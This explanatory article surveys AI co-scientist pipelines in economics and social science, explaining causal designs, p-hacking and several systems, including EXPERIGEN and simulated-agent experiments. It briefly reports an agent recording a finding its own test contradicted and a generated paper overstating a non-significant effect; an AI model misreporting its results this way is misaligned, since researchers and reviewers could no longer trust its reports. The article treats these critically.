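# AI Co-Scientists in Empirical Social Science: Automated Hypotheses and Unverified Causal Claims

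## What these systems do, and why causal claims are hard to check

A co-scientist system is software built on language models that proposes hypotheses and may also test them and write up the results. In economics, political science and neighbouring fields, a coding agent usually does the testing. This is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and continues until a task is done. It can download a public dataset, fit a statistical model to it, draw the graphs and draft an article presenting the results. Many of these articles make causal claims, which state that changing one thing, such as a tax or a school-leaving age, would change another. No instrument measures whether such a claim is true. Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, and have spent decades developing research designs to deal with it.

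The name comes from Google. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, introduced a group of cooperating agents that ran on Gemini 2.0, the company's language model. A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another criticises them as a reviewer would. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, in a tournament scored with Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players. Another agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the system then gives the scientist a research proposal to review. Google tested the system mainly in the life sciences, and at the 2025 launch described it as "not meant to automate the scientific process". On 19 May 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Co-Scientist* (2026) that the journal Nature had published the team's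 latest research on the system.

In *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues proposed using AI co-scientists in the social sciences to help compare theories and draft study plans, while people make the final decisions. They noted that developers had built and tested earlier systems almost entirely in computer science, chemistry and the life sciences. More broadly, the term "AI co-scientist" also covers pipelines that go beyond proposals and produce finished papers with estimates.

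### From a question to a paper

Suppose someone gives such a pipeline one question: does a rise in the minimum wage cut teenage employment?

The system starts with the literature, which can be divided on a causal question such as whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts this long dispute in *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), its background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Before 1990, most evidence supported the textbook view that employment falls, with a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage associated with a fall of 1 to 3 percent. David Card and Alan Krueger then compared fast-food restaurants on two sides of a state border and found no loss of jobs. A later analysis of 37 studies put the fall at 0.24 percent. A model can summarise this dispute, but the literature contains no agreed answer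 against which to check the model's own.

Next the system proposes narrower questions, such as whether hours fall while the number of jobs holds steady, or whether the effect appears only where wages were already low. This is hypothesis generation, the step before testing that determines which relationship to study. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, call it the "prescientific" step of empirical work. They observe that economists have many rigorous tools for testing hypotheses but have left finding them to intuition.

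Proposals take little effort to generate, so the pipeline has to screen them. It often uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks research in place of a human referee. A pipeline may also have a human gate, where it stops until a person approves, edits or rejects its output.

The agent then chooses the data and the design. It might take county employment records, pick out the states that raised their minimum wage in a certain year, and choose other states to compare them with. It must also decide which ages count as teenage and how many years to include. These choices lead to the identification strategy, which is the argument and research design a study uses to separate a causal effect from other explanations. If the argument is wrong, later steps in the pipeline can't correct it.

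Estimation is mostly coding, which coding agents do well. *Why AI Makes This 'The Most Exciting Time to Be a Social Scientist'* (Than, 2026) describes a Stanford workshop where the economist Rose Tan started from an empty folder and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to replicate a classic economics paper and write up the results as a manuscript. The political economist Andrew Hall reported that an AI-driven replication of his own 2020 paper on voting by mail took 45 minutes.

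Last, the system writes the paper, and a person or another model reviews it. How closely people check the work varies widely. At the same workshop, the economist Claudia Allende Santa Cruz said she reads every line of AI-written code and never gives an agent more than one job. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize, asked what would happen to peer review if the amount of plausible-looking research rose tenfold.

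### Correlation, cause and three designs

The agent might find that teenage employment is lower in states with higher minimum wages. This is a correlation, meaning that the two vary together. The higher minimum wage may have reduced employment. But low wage growth in a downturn can also lead legislators to raise the minimum wage, in which case the causation runs the other way. Some other difference between the states could also explain both.

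Statisticians make the problem exact with potential outcomes. Each state has an employment rate Y(1) that it would have with the rise and a rate Y(0) that it would have without. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody ever sees both numbers for the same state at the same time. Write D = 1 for states that raised the wage, D = 0 for the rest, and E for an average. The raw gap between the two groups then splits into two parts, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows:

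E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0])

The term after the equals sign is the effect of the rise on the states that adopted it. The term in round brackets is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if no state had adopted the rise. Researchers can compute the left-hand side from data, but to learn the effect they need a reason to think they have removed the bias. Each research design provides a different reason.

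A randomized experiment removes confounding by letting chance alone decide who receives a treatment. The treated and untreated groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded. This works only if the assignment is truly random and people comply with it. Many fields treat experiments as the gold standard because the experimenter controls the assignment and can document it. But researchers cannot randomly assign which states raise their minimum wage.

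An instrumental variable is a source of variation that moves the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. In the best-known example, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth in 1991 to estimate the effect of schooling on pay. American children born in the same year start school together but may leave on reaching a certain age, so those born early in the year can leave with less schooling. Men born in the last quarter had 0.15 more years of schooling than men born in the first, and earned about 1.4 percent more. Dividing the gap in earnings by the gap in schooling gives a return of roughly 9 percent for each year at school.

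That division is valid only if quarter of birth affects earnings through schooling alone, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. If quarter of birth were also linked to family income, for example, part of the 1.4 percent would be due to family income, but the calculation would still count it as an effect of schooling. Even when the restriction holds, the figure applies only to people whose schooling depended on their birthday.

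Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. They cite a count in which almost a quarter of the empirical working papers issued in 2018 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, mentioned it. Card and Krueger used this design in their border study. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after the increase and found that employment fell in eastern Pennsylvania and rose slightly in New Jersey.

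The design allows the groups to start at different levels, but it requires parallel trends, which means that without the policy, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. In an experiment, random assignment makes the groups comparable. Baker and colleagues point out that nothing similar justifies assuming parallel trends, because governments choose when to act and may well base that choice on how things are going.

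### One estimate and three possible truths

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. They are the shares of teenagers with jobs in two regions, and only the treated region raised its minimum wage.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 60% | 63% | +3 points |
| Comparison region | 58% | 60% | +2 points |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | | | +1 point |

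On these figures the rise increased teenage employment by 1 point, and a pipeline could write a fluent paper to that effect.

Now suppose that the treated region had been gaining 1 point more than its neighbour in every period, for reasons unrelated to wages, and would have continued to do so. It would have reached 63 percent anyway, so the true effect is zero. If it had been gaining 2 points more per period, it would have reached 64 percent without the policy, and the policy reduced employment by 1 point. The averages in the table are the same in each case, so rerunning the code, or rewriting it in another programming language, still returns +1. The error is in the assumption about what teenage employment in the treated region would have been if the wage had not changed, which no dataset records.

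Data from earlier periods would help. Researchers routinely plot the two groups over the years before a policy to see whether they moved together, and here the plot might reveal the treated region's faster growth. But a test for differing trends can fail to detect them, and *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) finds that the estimate is then generally biased. Trends can also be similar for years and diverge just when the policy begins. Economists study the effects of a national minimum wage by comparing low-wage with high-wage regions, and *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?* (2023) describes how diverging regional trends can bias the estimate enough to reverse its sign.

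Real data can look much like the invented table. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-known analysis of minimum wages and teenage employment. It compares 584 counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that stayed at the federal minimum. The estimate was a 2.77 percent fall in teenage employment. But the same calculation for 2006 gave a gap of −3.9 percent, so something was already making the two groups diverge before the increase.

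The obvious remedy is to adjust for the counties' differences in population, schooling, poverty and region. The adjusted estimate was −3.66 percent, while the 2006 gap hardly changed, to −3.8. If the same gap had recurred in 2007, it would account for the entire effect.

Wang and colleagues call parallel trends "fundamentally untestable" and ask instead how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion fell. They break the bias from an omitted factor into a product:

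bias = scale × selection × trend × alignment

Scale comes from the data. Selection measures how strongly the factor separates treated from comparison counties, trend measures how well it predicts changes in employment among the comparison counties, and alignment measures how far those two influences coincide. For the observed characteristics, the product is 0.154 × 2.548 × 0.117 × 0.194, or 0.0089, which is the difference between −2.77 and −3.66 percent. Large differences between the counties moved the estimate so little because those characteristics explained only about 1.4 percent of the variation in employment trends. The same formula shows how strong an unobserved factor would need to be to eliminate the result. A person or a model has to judge whether such a strong factor was present in 2007, using knowledge of local labour markets from outside the regression.

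### What a check can settle

A biologist can test a hypothesis from Google's system in the laboratory. An agent that designs machine-learning methods gets a benchmark score, and one that writes formal mathematics can submit its work to a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. All three checks happen outside the model, although a benchmark can be a poor measure of what its designers intended to test.

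Alizadeh and colleagues argue that social science has no direct counterpart to an accuracy score. Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about how to measure what they study, even before they ask about causes. Socioeconomic status can mean one person's income, a family's income, or a blend of income, wealth, education and occupation, and each choice implies a theory. The nearest thing to a benchmark may be a test that Dell and Rambachan describe, in which researchers check whether a machine-generated hypothesis still correlates with the outcome in data held out while the hypotheses were generated. This guards against chance findings, but a correlation that holds up in new data can still be given the wrong causal explanation.

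Researchers can occasionally check a non-experimental estimate against a randomised experiment, but most policies have no such experiment. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that researchers had evaluated by lottery and applied the standard statistical methods of the day to non-experimental data on the same programme. His estimates differed systematically from the experimental ones, and this result helped push economists towards the designs described above.

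Researchers check one another's work by repeating it in three ways. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the published numbers. Robustness testing means running other reasonable analyses on the same data, such as using different age limits or a different set of comparison counties. Replication means studying the same question with new data.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) presents the results of SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers studied the reproducibility, robustness and replicability of work by human social scientists. Miske and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that papers in economics and political science reproduced better than those in other fields, as did papers from journals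 that require authors to share data. The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026) reports that nearly 500 analysts in the robustness study worked on the same datasets and often reached different conclusions. Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), judged replications by thirteen measures, which gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3. They replicated only positive findings, so some shrinkage in effect sizes was to be expected.

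Those figures are discouraging for the literature that language models learn from, and even a paper that passes all three tests can be wrong about cause. The invented +1 reproduces perfectly. It may well be robust too, because every variant of the analysis can share the same mistaken assumption. Replication in another pair of regions would expose the error if the treated region's faster growth was a local coincidence. But if states tend to raise minimum wages when their labour markets are already improving, the new study would have the same bias and appear to confirm the old one.

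Robustness checks are further complicated because the same data can give opposite results without any error in the calculations. Baker and colleagues estimated how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affected adult deaths. Counting every county equally gave an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults, while weighting counties by population gave a decrease of 2.6. The first estimate describes the average county and the second describes the average adult, but a paper that reports only one can look complete.

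Such forks matter because researchers often judge statistical evidence by its p-value. This is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one obtained if the true effect were zero and the assumptions of the analysis held. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A p-value accounts for chance but not for flaws in the design. With millions of teenagers in each region, the +1 would have a tiny p-value, but the true effect could still be zero. A p-value also loses its meaning when researchers try many versions of an analysis and report the one that gives the result they want, which is called specification search or p-hacking. Twenty independent tries on data containing no effect will yield at least one significant result about 64 percent of the time. In practice the versions overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but a reader who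 sees only the published version cannot work it out. A related practice, hypothesizing after the results are known, means inventing a theory to fit a finding and presenting it as if it had come first.

Agents make the search easier to run and harder to see. Alizadeh and colleagues note that a user who keeps rewording a prompt until the output looks right is selecting among results, whether or not the user thinks of it that way. Repeating the same prompt is also a search, because a language model can respond differently each time. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest adding an agent that records every prompt, tool call and change of specification, but say that nobody has yet systematically built or evaluated such a component in social science. With a complete log, a referee could see how many regressions the pipeline ran before it settled on +1, but would still have to decide whether the two regions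 had been on the same path.

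## Demonstrations: finding hypotheses in data and in simulated people

Some systems look for hypotheses in records of what people have done, such as court decisions or online arguments. Others use language models to simulate people and run experiments on the simulations. Most of the evidence about either approach comes from the researchers who built the systems.

### From data to a hypothesis in four stages

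Dell and Rambachan describe a procedure that many of the data-based systems use. The data are usually unstructured, such as photographs, case notes or answers to open survey questions, and nobody has decided in advance what to measure in them. Each item x is paired with an outcome y. In their main example, x is a defendant's photograph and y is whether a judge kept the defendant in jail before trial. A hypothesis specifies a feature of x, and h(x) records whether x has that feature.

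Researchers first give every item x a score, r(x). The simplest score is the outcome itself, but many researchers prefer a prediction of the outcome from x alone, because they can also compute it for items that never existed, such as an altered photograph. They then use the scores to build contrasts, for example case notes from the top and bottom of the ranking, or two versions of one face. Next, a person or a language model interprets the contrasting examples by putting the difference into words, and this description is the hypothesis.

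Finally, researchers measure the named feature in held-out data and check whether it goes with the outcome:

validity = E[y | h(x) = 1] − E[y | h(x) = 0]

This has the same form as the raw gap between states that raised the minimum wage and states that did not, and it can contain selection bias for the same reason.

### Mug shots and the decision to jail

The best-known worked example used no language model. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Judges detained 23.3 percent of defendants.

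Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict from the pixels of a mug shot whether the judge would detain the defendant. A separate model used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen released one, so guessing would give 0.5. The two models together reached 0.780, and the mug shot model alone reached 0.625. On this measure, the face accounts for (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or 44.6 percent, of the predictable part of judges' decisions. On a measure based on explained variance, the share is about 27 percent.

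Age, sex, race, skin tone, four facial traits from earlier psychology research, and people's guesses about who would be jailed explained only 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what it had detected had not been identified.

To find out what else was there, the researchers needed contrasts. Two real faces differ in too many ways at once, and changing the pixels of a photograph directly to raise the prediction produces something that no longer looks like a face. So they trained a generative model, g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and made the changes to z instead:

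z′ ← z + η∇r(g(z))

Here ∇r is the direction in which the predicted chance of detention rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Repeating the step produces pairs of synthetic faces that look very similar but differ in that predicted chance.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people name the differences, because they might have read their own ideas into the pictures. They paid people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, and told them whether they were right. Accuracy rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. The participants then described what they had learned to look for, and many said the lower-risk face was better groomed. When the researchers made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, participants named a wider, heavier face as the sign of lower risk.

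Other people then rated real mug shots from 9,604 cases outside the training data. Judges had detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the gap was 7 points. Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. But the two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.

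The researchers ran many models on those 9,604 cases while writing the article, which risked fitting their conclusions to that sample. They therefore left another 19,009 cases unexamined until the journal accepted the paper. Their main results also held in those cases.

Grooming and face shape predict detention in this county, but it is harder to tell whether judges react to them. A judge hears the police account of the arrest and sometimes the defendant's family, and neither is in the data. If defendants with supportive families tend to look tidier, judges could be responding to the family, and the mug shot would still predict their decisions.

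Ludwig and Mullainathan checked several such explanations. The new features did not appear to be stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also tested whether judges might be using the face to judge the risk of rearrest. A one-unit rise in the face score went with a rise of 0.6963 in detention, compared with 0.6103 for a one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk. If the face mattered only through risk, one unit of face score would have to correspond to 0.6963 / 0.6103, or 1.141, units of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.6127. Nobody can observe the rearrests that jailed defendants would have had, but the link would need to be nearly five times as strong among them for the overall figure to reach 1.141. The researchers tentatively concluded that judges were making mistakes.

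Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which members of the public played the judge. Participants saw criminal records and randomly altered mug shots, and were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause, although the decisions were hypothetical and the participants were not judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing a causal effect on real judges is "obviously beyond the scope" of their article. They defend the procedure as a source of ideas worth testing, and argue that finding a correlation and then debunking it is also useful. They accept that the procedure will miss true causes that don't appear in raw correlations, which researchers can find only with theory or other background knowledge.

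### Many hypotheses, one test set

Held-out data protect against chance findings only under certain conditions, and Dell and Rambachan describe several ways the protection can fail. One condition is that nothing from the test set reaches the hypothesis generator. This is hard to guarantee with a language model, which may have been trained on the same data.

Testing more hypotheses also produces more false positives. Dell and Rambachan cite a 2023 pipeline by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues that generated 3,296 candidate hypotheses, 13 of which remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. If all 3,296 had been false, about 165 would still have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below about 0.000015.

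When researchers pick the hypothesis that performs best on the test set and report its result, the measured effect tends to be too large, because the top hypothesis is likely to have benefited from luck as well as real signal. Researchers can correct for this statistically or test the hypothesis again on unused data, but every case they set aside for testing is one they can't use to find hypotheses.

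Researchers can also ask how much of the signal the named hypotheses capture. Dell and Rambachan call this completeness:

completeness = (performance of the hypotheses − performance of a naive baseline) / (performance of the benchmark − performance of the baseline)

They tried this on a survey in which people explained in their own words why they expected inflation. Respondents' recorded characteristics explained 10.8 percent of the variation in their expectations. Adding 20 machine-named themes raised this to 14.7 percent, and adding the original researchers' 479 hand-coded features raised it to 18.4 percent. The 20 themes therefore recovered 3.9 of a possible 7.6 percentage points, or 51 percent. That is a good result for so little labour, but completeness measures prediction, and a theme such as blaming the president could predict people's expectations without affecting them.

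Dell and Rambachan treat the output as material for later causal studies. In another of their examples, child protection investigators who made better decisions were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence that a child was receiving adequate care. They leave open whether training other investigators to look for such evidence would improve their decisions.

### Two agents that test and revise

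The four-stage procedure ends with testing. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sen Gupta, SI and colleagues, 2026) presents EXPERIGEN, a system that uses each test result to form the next hypothesis. One language-model agent, the Generator, proposes a hypothesis from a summary of the dataset and a few sample observations. A second, the Experimenter, decides how to measure it, chooses control variables and a statistical test, and writes and runs the code. It can also use a language model to label features that code can't easily detect, such as whether a comment contains an emotional appeal. It then sends the Generator a p-value, an effect size and advice on what to try next.

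The search has an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop the Generator proposes a fresh idea, H, which should score highly on

A(H) = plausibility of H + novelty of H compared with hypotheses already accepted

The rule is based on Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The designers use a prompt to tell the language model to balance the two terms, but no program calculates either one, so the formula describes what they want from the model.

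In the inner loop, the agents revise that one idea up to T times, adding controls or narrowing the conditions under which it should hold. EXPERIGEN accepts a version only if its p-value is below 0.05 / T, which is 0.0125 for the four steps used in some of the tests. This correction covers only the revisions of a single idea. If the system tried 30 false ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of being accepted, it would accept 1.5 of them on average. The true risk may be higher, because the correction assumes that the tests were fixed beforehand, while the Generator chooses each revision after seeing results from the same data. Sen Gupta and colleagues therefore retest accepted hypotheses on held-out data before counting them as significant.

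The best evidence for EXPERIGEN's design is a hypothesis it rejected. In speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts that the speaker is a Republican. An earlier method, HypotheSAEs, accepted this as a sign of partisan language. EXPERIGEN found the same correlation, then checked which party had controlled the session. The phrase is part of routine business, which the majority party runs, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The Experimenter found that the relationship reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. Testing on held-out speeches from the same Republican-majority sessions would not have revealed the reversal.

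That check worked because the dataset recorded the majority party, but the system has no comparable way to control for something nobody recorded. Another of its hypotheses concerns ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. EXPERIGEN found that the first reply to a post won an award 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for later replies. The gap remained after controls for twelve features of the reply's quality, and also when the Experimenter included only the period when the original poster was still active. Sen Gupta and colleagues attribute it to posters reading early comments more carefully. But people may also reply fastest to posts with an obvious flaw, whose writers could be the easiest to persuade.

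The same example contains a plainer error. When the Experimenter tested how success varies with time, it logged a steady decline and "no optimal window detected". Yet the hypothesis added to the bank of validated findings includes an optimal window, from 30 minutes to two hours after the post.

### EXPERIGEN's results

Sen Gupta and colleagues compared EXPERIGEN with earlier methods on ten prediction tasks, five of them from *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They gave each method's hypotheses to a language model or a simple statistical model and measured how accurately it classified new examples. When the task was to spot deceptive reviews from an unfamiliar source, accuracy was 85.2 percent with EXPERIGEN's hypotheses and 77.7 percent with those from the best earlier hypothesis generator. Across all the tasks, EXPERIGEN found two to four times as many statistically significant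 hypotheses as the earlier methods.

Revision accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers removed the inner loop, accuracy on deceptive reviews fell from 85.1 to 72.4 percent, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 16 to 6.

They also had data scientists review the accepted hypotheses. The reviewers rejected fewer than 5 percent of EXPERIGEN's hypotheses and 20 to 25 percent of those from earlier methods. Sen Gupta and colleagues call this rejection rate the false discovery rate, a term that usually means the share of reported positive findings that are false. A reviewer can catch a bad test or an obvious confounder, but may be unable to detect a confounder that is missing from the data. We therefore can't read the 5 percent figure as the share of causal claims that are wrong.

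In another test, which bears more directly on whether the Experimenter can be trusted, they asked it to validate 20 hypotheses from peer-reviewed studies. With its default model, Qwen3-32B, it got 70 percent of the easy ones right, 60 percent of those that needed control variables or derived measures, and 50 percent of the hardest. With OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, it got 90, 80 and 70 percent. Current models are stronger still and might well do better. These percentages are rough, since the 20 hypotheses were split into three groups.

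Five professors also rated the novelty of hypotheses about ChangeMyView, and in 88 percent of the ratings they judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel. The main text describes 25 hypotheses, but according to the appendix the professors gave 25 ratings to ten hypotheses, which the researchers had drawn from a set they already classed as novel. Searching the literature for all the datasets, the researchers themselves found that about 40 percent of the significant hypotheses were new.

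EXPERIGEN's builders also tested one of its hypotheses in the field, on the website of a large consumer brand. From records of past visits, EXPERIGEN proposed that sign-up forms centred on the page with a soft shadow behind them would get 3.8 times as many sign-ups per visit. The researchers registered the hypothesis in advance and randomly split traffic evenly between the existing design and a new one. The new design brought in about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one about 3,400, an increase of 344 percent.

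Because visitors were randomly assigned to a design, this is good evidence that the new design caused the increase on that website. But the test compared two whole designs, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the centring, the shadow or any other change. The result is also a single success, from a setting where experiments are cheap and the outcome is a click.

### Experiments on simulated people

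A system can manipulate any cause when its subjects are simulated. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) presents a system that takes a short description of a social situation, proposes hypotheses about it and tests them on agents running on GPT-4.

The system is organised around a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that specify which variables cause which others. People often draw it as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A model in which income causes health implies that changing someone's income would change their health, but changing their health would not change their income.

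In one demonstration the researchers typed only "two people bargaining over a mug". The system chose the outcome (whether the two made a deal) and three possible causes: the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's sentimental attachment to the mug. These choices form the causal model, which determines the rest of the study. To vary the causes, the system picked nine budgets and nine minimum prices, all between $3 and $25, and five levels of attachment from none to extreme. There was one conversation for each of the 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 combinations.

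For every conversation, the system gave one agent the role of buyer and another the role of seller, and wrote the relevant budget, price or attachment into their prompts. The agents took turns to speak. After each statement a further language model read the transcript and decided whether the conversation should go on, up to a limit of 20 statements. The system then asked whether the two had agreed on a price, and fitted the equation it had specified at the start. Leaving out the constant, the result was:

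chance of a deal = 0.037 × budget − 0.035 × minimum price − 0.025 × attachment

Half the conversations ended in a deal. An extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and an extra dollar on the seller's minimum price lowered it by 3.5 points. Each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points (p = 0.044).

Because the system sets the causes itself and tries every combination, it avoids the selection bias that affects studies of real policies. Fixing the equation beforehand also leaves less room for specification search. Manning and colleagues used the mug data to show what can go wrong otherwise, by analysing what determined the length of each conversation. In the correct analysis, the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both had significant effects. Both effects shrank towards zero and lost significance when they added a control for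 whether the pair reached a deal. The deal was itself a result of the budget and the minimum price, so controlling for it hid part of their effects.

A paper can still summarize a fixed analysis inaccurately. In a simulated bail hearing, the effect of the defendant's remorse on bail had a p-value of 0.056. The paper's results section calls this effect unclear, but its introduction says that a remorseful defendant got lower bail.

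### Predicting an auction

Running these four experiments took about five hours and cost more than $1,000, so Manning and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could have predicted the results instead. They tested this most closely with an auction in which three agents bid for a piece of art, and they chose the hypotheses for it themselves. Each agent had one of seven private maximum budgets between $50 and $350, which gave 343 auctions.

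Economic theory predicts that the price in this kind of auction should end up near the second-highest budget, because bidding stops when only one bidder is left. Manning and colleagues excluded 80 auctions that reached the limit on statements before they finished, and compared the prices in the rest with this prediction. They also described each auction to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the final price.

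Then, for each auction, they fitted the causal model to all the other auctions and put the resulting equation into GPT-4's prompt. The table gives each method's mean squared error and its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

| Source of the prediction | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |
| Fitted causal model, calculated directly | 725 | $27 |
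| GPT-4 with the fitted causal model | 1,505 | $39 |
| GPT-4 with the description only | 8,628 | $93 |

Without help, GPT-4 predicted prices very badly. Always guessing the average price, about $187, would have missed by roughly $62. Giving GPT-4 the fitted model cut its squared error to about a sixth, but it still did worse than calculating the same equation mechanically. Manning and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have made arithmetic mistakes or kept using other information.

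Across the four scenarios, GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of 10 of the 12 effects, but its estimates of their size were on average 13.2 times too large.

Manning and colleagues conclude that a language model "knows more than it can (immediately) tell". Put more cautiously, GPT-4 agents behave in regular ways that an experiment can measure but that GPT-4 can't accurately describe when asked. This is a good reason to run the simulation instead of asking the model directly, but it doesn't show whether people would behave in the same way.

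The close match with auction theory does not settle that, because each agent's prompt contained a maximum budget, and bidders who stop at their maximum will produce a price near the second-highest budget almost automatically. The match shows that the agents could follow the rules of an auction over many turns. Real bidders may get carried away or be unsure what a painting is worth to them, and the experiment included neither possibility.

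### From simulated people to real ones

The statistics of a simulated experiment describe the simulation. For example, Manning and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 for attachment to the mug. That calculation accounts for chance variation between GPT-4 conversations, but not for the difference between GPT-4 and a person selling a mug. Running more conversations would not account for that difference either.

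Manning and colleagues acknowledge "the fundamental jump from simulations to human subjects". They also don't know which personal traits an agent needs beyond those in the hypothesis. The agents in the mug experiment had no age, income or personality unless the causal model called for one, and adding such details might change the results.

They argue that the system is useful because it is fast and open. Researchers can override its decisions at any step, and can export the whole experiment, with its transcripts, for others to rerun. They write that the simulations are, at a minimum, dress rehearsals for research on people. They are more excited that the results might sometimes carry over to the real world. They cite other studies in which simulated subjects predicted human behaviour in new tasks, but their own four experiments included no human participants.

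Parts of the mug experiment would be easy to repeat with people. An experimenter could hand each buyer a budget, promise each seller a minimum payment, and count the deals. Attachment would be harder to reproduce, because telling a person to feel extreme love for a mug probably wouldn't work the way it does with a language model.

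## Demonstrations: pipelines that go from a question to a paper

Manning and colleagues' bargaining experiment ended with an equation. Other systems go on to write the article, or automate the choice of identification strategy, the step on which a causal article most depends. These systems differ in where their hypotheses come from and in what can stop a bad one.

### Four theories for every pattern

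Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, who teach finance at the University of Rochester and Penn State, started from results they already had. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, they searched company accounts for signals that might predict which shares would beat the market. They identified more than 30,000, tested how well each one predicted returns, and compared them with 200 anomalies (patterns in share prices that accepted theories of financial markets don't explain) from the finance literature, which left 95 new ones.

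A website that Velikov had built turned the statistics for each signal into a report that resembled a published anomaly paper but didn't explain the anomaly. To add explanations, Novy-Marx and Velikov told Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, to invent a descriptive name for each signal and write four papers about it, each with a different hypothesis and a different theory to justify it. This produced 380 papers in about 12 hours.

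The papers follow the usual order, with an introduction first and results later, but the model wrote every theory to fit results that already existed. This is hypothesizing after the results, and a simple ratio shows why it is a problem. A finding supports one theory over another to the extent that the theory made the finding more likely:

support for theory A over theory B = P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)

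A theory written before seeing the data can fail by predicting the wrong result. A model that already has the result can write any number of theories under which that result was likely. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1, so the result can't be used to choose between them.

Financial economists tend to explain an anomaly by saying either that the shares return more because they are riskier or that investors are making a mistake about them. The difference matters to investors because a mistake can disappear once enough people trade on it. If the four explanations for each signal exclude one another, at most one in four can be right, and at least 285 of the 380 papers are wrong about the cause even if all 95 signals do predict returns. In practice, some of the explanations may be compatible, and several could be partly true.

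Searching for signals carries the separate risk of chance findings. Novy-Marx and Velikov kept about 0.3 percent of the signals, far fewer than the 5 percent that would pass the usual threshold by luck, although they dropped some for being familiar rather than false. Someone who read only one of the papers wouldn't know that three others explained the same numbers differently.

Novy-Marx and Velikov published all the papers along with the code that produced them. Velikov calls the exercise "an early warning signal of what's coming with modern AI capabilities" and thinks peer review will have to adapt. Penn State describes the papers as nearly indistinguishable from human work, but reports no test of whether referees could tell them apart.

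### Questions that the data can answer

Language models often propose research questions that the available data can't answer. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to fix this with a pipeline called Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research. They contrast it with Project APE, a University of Zurich pipeline that writes policy papers with hardly any human involvement.

HLER inspects the dataset before it proposes research questions. One agent lists the variables, and another calculates summary statistics, counts missing values and measures how strongly pairs of variables correlate. A third agent receives these results and proposes several questions, which the system screens for feasibility. The pipeline then stops at its first human gate, where a researcher picks a question or asks for a new batch.

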